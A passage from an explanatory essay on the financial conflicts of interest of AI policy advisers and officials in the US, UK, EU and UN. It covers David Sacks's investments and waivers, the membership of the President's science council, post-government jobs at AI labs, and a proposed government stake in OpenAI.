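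Several of the policies Sacks promoted could have helped his investments. He worked to remove restrictions on exports of AI chips, and in May 2025 he negotiated a deal to send 500,000 chips, mostly made by Nvidia, to the United Arab Emirates. He helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, which promoted autonomous drones, while holding stakes in companies that make them. He also backed a law on stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a constant price. Craft owned 7.8% of BitGo, a company that works with issuers of stablecoins, a stake worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation.

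His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, told The New York Times that none of his holdings had benefited from the Emirates deal and that the stablecoin law contained no specific benefit for BitGo. The second claim is probably true, but a company can still gain from a law that helps its whole industry. The newspaper showed that his policies suited his portfolio, but not that he chose them for that reason. Someone who has invested in AI for years probably believes in it, and might have given the same advice after selling everything.

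Sacks said on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments "at a substantial cost to my net worth". This is plausible, because full-time officials can defer the tax when the government makes them sell, but special government employees like Sacks cannot, so he would have had to pay it. The prices of leading AI companies also rose sharply after he sold. But he may still have gained on the shares he kept.

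He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among Craft's investments. Hoffman's account was narrower. She said the office had decided that Craft should sell his investments in some types of AI company and could keep others. If her account is right, the ethics office is partly responsible for which types he could keep.

Some of Sacks's opponents thought his investments were not the main problem. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, told the public radio network NPR, in a report carried by KIOS, that his "bigger problem" was with Sacks's judgement. He said Sacks cared only about the industry's dominance and ignored public safety. If Bannon was right, an adviser with the same opinions and no investments would have been no better.

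### The 130-day limit

Special government employees face lighter rules because they may work no more than 130 days a year, or about two and a half days a week. In September 2025 Warren and seven other members of Congress wrote to Sacks to ask how many days he had worked. They calculated that he would have reached the limit on 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration (Senator Warren's office, 2025). Craft said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay below the limit.

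The count of days mattered because a regular employee could not have kept taking Craft's money for time spent working for the government. But the count depended on what the White House considered a day's work, and a day when an adviser in California answers a few emails about chip exports is hard to classify. The government did not publish a count. Sacks left the post in March 2026 when his 130 days ran out, according to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*.

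### The President's council

Sacks then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, alongside Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The council writes reports and recommends policy. Sacks still held the post in mid-November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Was Jensen Taken Out Over Open Source?* (2026).

The other members include Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta and owns a large part of it; Michael Dell, whose company sells computers for AI; and the head of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) counted 12 of the council's 13 members as executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. The project campaigns against corporate influence in government, and "significant" is its judgement, though the word clearly applies to Zuckerberg's investments.

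Members of advisory councils like this one normally serve as special government employees, so the criminal statute covers them, with several exceptions. Under the Office of Government Ethics' regulations, the statute does not cover advice on broad policy that affects a large and diverse group of people. A report on science education would therefore not raise a problem for anyone, but a recommendation about AI developers or chip makers probably would, because it concerns one industry.

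A general exemption lets advisory committee members discuss a matter if it affects their employer only as part of its industry. It covers an interest that comes from the member's job but not one that comes from owning the employer's shares. So a salaried Meta engineer with no shares could advise on rules for AI developers, while Mark Zuckerberg, who owns Meta shares, would need a waiver or have to step aside. Because he would be on an advisory committee, the White House could use the easier test for granting a waiver.

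Recusal would not work well on this council. The studies of drug advisers suggested letting conflicted experts speak but leaving the vote to others. If all 12 members the project counted stepped aside from a vote on AI, one would remain. The council would have needed different members for any such rule to be practical.

Ethics groups have separately asked whether Dell's advisory role created a conflict of interest that nobody had addressed, after his company won a Pentagon contract worth nearly $9 billion in May 2026. There is no evidence that the council was involved in the contract, and Dell's company was a large government supplier long before he joined the council.

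Sacks remained influential after he left the czar's office. The article in Formosa Deportiva says he reportedly persuaded Trump in May 2026 to drop an order that would have subjected AI models to longer government review. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that some officials had privately looked into whether he stood to gain from blocking new rules. Sacks has accused his opponents of a similar conflict. He claimed on his podcast, according to Freedom Bunker, that Anthropic had been funding AI safety groups for years and that they were "deeply aligned" with a company about to sell shares. METR, one of the safety groups, denies taking money from any lab. Sacks's reasoning would also make Craft's investments a reason to doubt him.

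### The officials named in autumn 2026

In October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to succeed Sacks as AI czar and to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report should be due around early February 2027.

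All four hold full-time posts that require Senate confirmation. Unlike Sacks, they must therefore file public financial reports and cannot receive the easier kind of waiver. The reports give the value of each asset only as a range.

The coverage of Clayton's appointment dealt more with his career than his finances. He was a corporate lawyer and led the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. Financial Express reports that he later chaired the board of Apollo Global Management, a private investment company. *Trump megnevezte a Fehér Ház AI-főnökét*, in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, reports that Apollo has put billions of dollars into financing AI and digital infrastructure. This does not show that Clayton owns Apollo shares now. If he does, a decision that slowed data centre construction could cost him money even though Apollo is not an AI company. Kupor, a former managing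 partner of Andreessen Horowitz, has a comparable history.

Full-time officials can still keep large AI investments. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, leads the administration's effort to build AI infrastructure and has offered federal land for data centres. ProPublica's *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands* reported that he had between $18.1 million and $64.4 million invested in AI companies, based on an analysis by a group that campaigns to protect public land. When he took office, he agreed to resign from his positions at Arthur Ventures, the investment firm he had co-founded, but did not agree to give up his financial interest in it.

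Ethics lawyers told ProPublica that this appeared to be legal under the criminal statute, which sets a high burden of proof. Under a separate rule, which carries no criminal penalties, officials are supposed to avoid matters that would create the appearance of a conflict. Richard Painter, who was President George W. Bush's chief ethics lawyer, said he would have insisted that Burgum stay away from decisions that benefit an industry he is heavily invested in. Burgum's department replied that he had met his ethics obligations and that his investments did not drive his decisions.

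The same investigation found that 380 of Trump's political appointees or their spouses had shares in Nvidia or some other financial connection to it. This figure sounds worse than it is, because Nvidia had become the world's most valuable company, many ordinary investors owned some of it, and most of the 380 presumably had no say over chips. Still, an agency might have difficulty finding an official without any AI investments.

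### Britain, the European Union and the international panels

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is part of a government department, and its staff are civil servants. The Civil Service Management Code requires them to declare any shares whose value they could increase through their official position, and to follow the department's instructions about keeping or selling those shares. The code does not ban staff outright from owning shares in AI companies, and most staff declarations stay inside the department.

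Ian Hogarth became chair of the institute's forerunner in June 2023. Two months earlier, in a Financial Times essay calling for companies to slow down, he had disclosed that he had invested in dozens of AI start-ups, including Anthropic. When the government appointed him, it said he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models, the large general-purpose models his team would test. This was sensible, because his team's findings could directly affect those companies. But he was also a partner in a venture capital firm, so he could still gain if AI start-ups in general did well.

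Matt Clifford had a broader conflict. He wrote the British government's AI plan of January 2025 and then advised the prime minister on it for about six months, and he had also co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in people starting technology companies. A plan to help AI businesses grow could benefit almost any company in such a portfolio, so a rule against owning shares in model developers would have done little to reduce the conflict. The main argument for accepting it was that the government wanted advice on start-ups from someone who had built them.

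The European Union is stricter about publishing advisers' interests. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel that advises regulators and can warn them about risks from general-purpose models. Article 68 requires the experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or models, and each must draw up a public declaration of interests. The article does not mention shares, but an expert who owned a substantial part of a lab could hardly claim to be independent of it. A small holding is less clear, and the Act leaves the EU's AI Office to manage such conflicts.

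| Adviser or official | Can the public see the interests? | Are AI shares barred? |
|---|---|---|
| US special government employee | The waiver, on request; the full report is usually confidential | No, but the person needs a waiver or exemption, or must step aside |
| US official confirmed by the Senate | Yes, in ranges of value | No, unless the person's ethics agreement requires a sale |
| UK AI Security Institute staff | Mostly no | No, but the department can order a sale |
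| EU scientific panel | Yes | Not expressly, but members must be independent of AI providers |

The United Nations General Assembly created another scientific panel in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The limit on affiliations could stop one lab from filling the panel with its employees, but it would not stop professors from different universities from all owning shares in the same lab.

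Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal chairs the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the evidence on AI risks for governments. The report names its contributors and their institutions, so readers can see who works for an AI lab but not whether a professor owns shares in one. An undisclosed holding probably matters less here than on a body that makes rules, because many other contributors review the text and anyone can check the studies it cites.

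### Officials who join the labs

An official with no shares may still hope that a lab will hire him, and labs pay partly in equity. In the United States, the conflict-of-interest statute covers an official who is already negotiating for a job. After he leaves, a separate law permanently bars him from representing a new employer to the government on specific matters he handled personally, such as a contract. Senior officials also cannot lobby their old agency for one year, and the most senior cannot lobby the executive branch's top officials for two years.

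These rules restrict contact with the government but not employment. An official who wrote AI policy could join a lab the day after he resigned, receive shares and advise the lab on how to deal with his former colleagues, as long as he did not contact them on its behalf.

Two of the best-known moves in 2026 came too long after the officials had left government for such limits to matter. Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, became Meta's president in January, eight years after leaving government. Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in the same administration, joined Anthropic's board in February, five years after leaving. Neither could easily have shaped policy in the hope of these particular jobs, but both presumably still knew people in the second Trump administration, and a cooling-off period doesn't address those connections.

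A closer example is Britain's Rishi Sunak, who set up the country's AI safety institute as prime minister, left office in July 2024 and became an adviser to Anthropic in October 2025. The committee that then vetted such appointments told him not to lobby the British government for the company until July 2026, two years after he left office, but it had no power to enforce its conditions. He said he would give his pay to charity, which would remove most of his financial motive, but the company would still benefit from a former prime minister's advice.

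### A government that owns shares in OpenAI

In mid-2026 the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed giving the federal government 5% of the company. *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a source told Reuters in July that the White House had not discussed such a stake with Anthropic. Trump had said he was considering ways to offer the public a stake in leading AI companies. By November 2026 neither OpenAI nor the government had announced an agreement.

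The argument for the idea is that the public would share in the profits of a technology that might disrupt its jobs. The objection is that the government would be regulating a company it partly owned. The conflict-of-interest statute covers officials' interests and not the government's, so an official who protected the value of the government's shares would not violate it.

The amount of money may matter less than it seems. OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 implied that the company was worth about $500 billion, so a 5% government stake would have been worth $25 billion. A safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost the government $2.5 billion, a small sum compared with annual federal spending of about $7 trillion. The government also already has a financial interest in every profitable company through the 21% corporate tax.

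But the tax applies to all the labs, while the stake would be in only one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models and later lifted them. If the government had owned part of OpenAI then, Anthropic could reasonably have wondered whether officials were protecting an investment. Harvard's professors worried about the same kind of favouritism in 1980.

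Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a public fund to own nearly half of every American AI company. Equal stakes would remove most of the government's reason to favour one lab over another, but would give it a much larger interest in the whole industry's profits. A strict safety rule could reduce the value of every share in the fund.
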